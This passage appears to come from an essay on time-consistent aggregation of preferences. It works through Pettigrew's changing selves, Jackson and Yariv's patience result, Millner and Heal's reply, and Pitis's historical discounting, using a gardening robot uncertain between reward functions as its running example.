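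Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives a person's other selves a more direct role. In one example, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. In another, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest by the day she receives both an invitation to join a band and an offer to study physics. Pettigrew proposes that people should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. He also argues that an agent open to exploitation isn't necessarily irrational, which weakens the objection that recalculation leads to losing trades.

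An average of selves needs a common scale for their values, which was the original problem, and min-max normalization is one of the solutions he considers. Suppose the gardening robot gave equal weight to Monday's rate of 3 and Tuesday's rate of 1. If it averages in flower points, it values a vegetable point at 2 flower points and plants beans. If it averages in vegetable points, it values a flower point at 2/3 of a vegetable point, so a vegetable point is worth exactly 1.5 flower points and the robot is indifferent.

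The analogy with changing selves is also imperfect. Blandine's younger self wanted something and perhaps made sacrifices for it. Monday's robot had the same candidates and credences as Wednesday's and differed only in its options, so it is hard to see what Wednesday's robot could owe Monday's.

### Groups whose members differ in patience

Economists have met the same problem in groups. A discount factor is the number by which a person multiplies a benefit's value for each period they have to wait for it. The main result of *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2015) is that if members of a group have different discount factors, every way of combining their preferences that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship must be time-inconsistent.

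Jackson and Yariv (2011), in a draft of the same paper, give the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, who have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and add their utilities with equal weights. Ten units today are worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the couple, and fifteen tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the ten. If both rewards are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the fifteen. When the day comes, they face the original choice and take the ten, although each of them is consistent alone.

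Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that this result combines three different properties:

- With time consistency, the plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- With time invariance, the group ranks possible futures in the same way on whatever day it considers them.
- With stationarity, the group's ranking on a given day stays the same if every option moves one day later.

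Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. Unless one member dictates, a group whose members differ in patience can't have stationary preferences, so it has to give up time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, which is why they find time inconsistency.

The couple can keep to their plan if they multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor every day. On the second day, Constantine's weight is then 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. Waiting is worth 15 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 13.35 and the ten units are worth 13, so they wait as planned. However, Constantine's share of the total weight falls below 1% after ten days. Millner and Heal show that this method is equivalent to keeping each person's weight constant and counting their utility over their whole life from the first day. The weights shift only when utility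 is counted from a later day. Ma (2023), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, a correction to their article, shows by example that adjusting the weights this way is sufficient for time consistency but not always necessary.

Restoring equal weights each morning is the couple's version of recalculating the scales. A robot can also recalculate them by accident. If two candidate reward functions discount the future at different rates, a robot that keeps both scales but restarts the discounting each day changes the exchange rate between them. To keep the exchange rate constant, it has to keep discounting from the original date. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove the corresponding result for a single agent whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent is time-consistent exactly when its later weights on future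 times are proportional to its initial weights.

They also show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. A prize starts at 1/2 and grows to 2/3, 3/4 and so on for as long as the agent leaves it. An agent that looks only one step ahead always plans to take the prize at the next step, so it never does.

Whether the original date deserves this authority depends on the case, and Millner and Heal offer two. In the first, twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends her share quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner looks only at the future, treats their claims as equal, and gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair. The day of the bequest matters here because that is when the planner had something to divide.

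Millner and Heal's other case is a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. Whoever is alive in each period decides how much to extract, and earlier generations have no say. Time invariance is then a plausible description of what will happen, though Millner and Heal don't claim that the country ought to decide this way.

The same candidate reward functions are present throughout, as the twins are, but nothing was divided between them on the day the owner opened the box, so neither has used up a share. The starting date would matter more if the designer had given each candidate a fixed number of votes to use over the robot's life, as in Nash voting.

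Studies of real groups give some support to weights that depend on the past. In the draft's laboratory experiments, where people chose for others with different discount factors, three quarters of the choosers were biased towards the present and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that these one-off choices test stationarity. A test of consistency would have to give the group the first instalment of a plan and then ask the chooser again. They also cite a study by Abi Adams and colleagues, in which household spending fits weights that change over time in the consistent way much better than it fits a single shared discount factor.

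### Remembering the start, and letting it fade

A consistent agent has to remember something about its past, and Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, works out how much. (A Markovian reward depends only on the present situation and action, not on what came before.) In his example, an agent adds the values of work and play. Each day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9:

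| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. If it weighs the two equally again tomorrow, it faces the same table, so it plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no set of weights depending only on the present situation can avoid this in general. The proof assumes that the agent and each of its objectives satisfy the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency, that the agent is indifferent whenever every objective is, and that the objectives may discount differently. He solves the problem by multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor at every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70 and another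 day of play first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work. It needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, rather than its full past. A robot with fixed scales needs to remember even less if its candidates discount alike, since it can remember a rate of 3 and forget the weedkiller.

Pitis doesn't conclude that agents should always be consistent. Dynamic consistency makes the first period a dictator over all the others, and he thinks that a generation shouldn't be stuck with the preferences of its ancestors. He suggests two compromises. The agent can reset its weights every $N$ steps, or it can let the influence of the past fade gradually, which he calls historical discounting. He tried the second on an agent that begins by valuing play every day and, over ten days, comes to value it only occasionally. The parameter $\eta$ determines how much of the old weights the agent keeps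 at each step:

| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value by the first day's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With $\eta$ at 0.9, the first day's planner gets 97% of the best possible value, and the agent still adapts to its new preferences. This result depends on discounting, which makes the first planner nearly indifferent to the distant future. A candidate reward function that weights every day equally would lose more.

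Fading also makes sense here because the agent's preferences change. But the gardening robot's candidates are the same on Friday as they were on Monday. If it let Monday's rate of 3 fade towards Tuesday's rate of 1, the rate would eventually drop below 1.5. As long as replanting was easy enough, the robot would then dig up its beans and plant roses without learning anything new about what its owner wanted.
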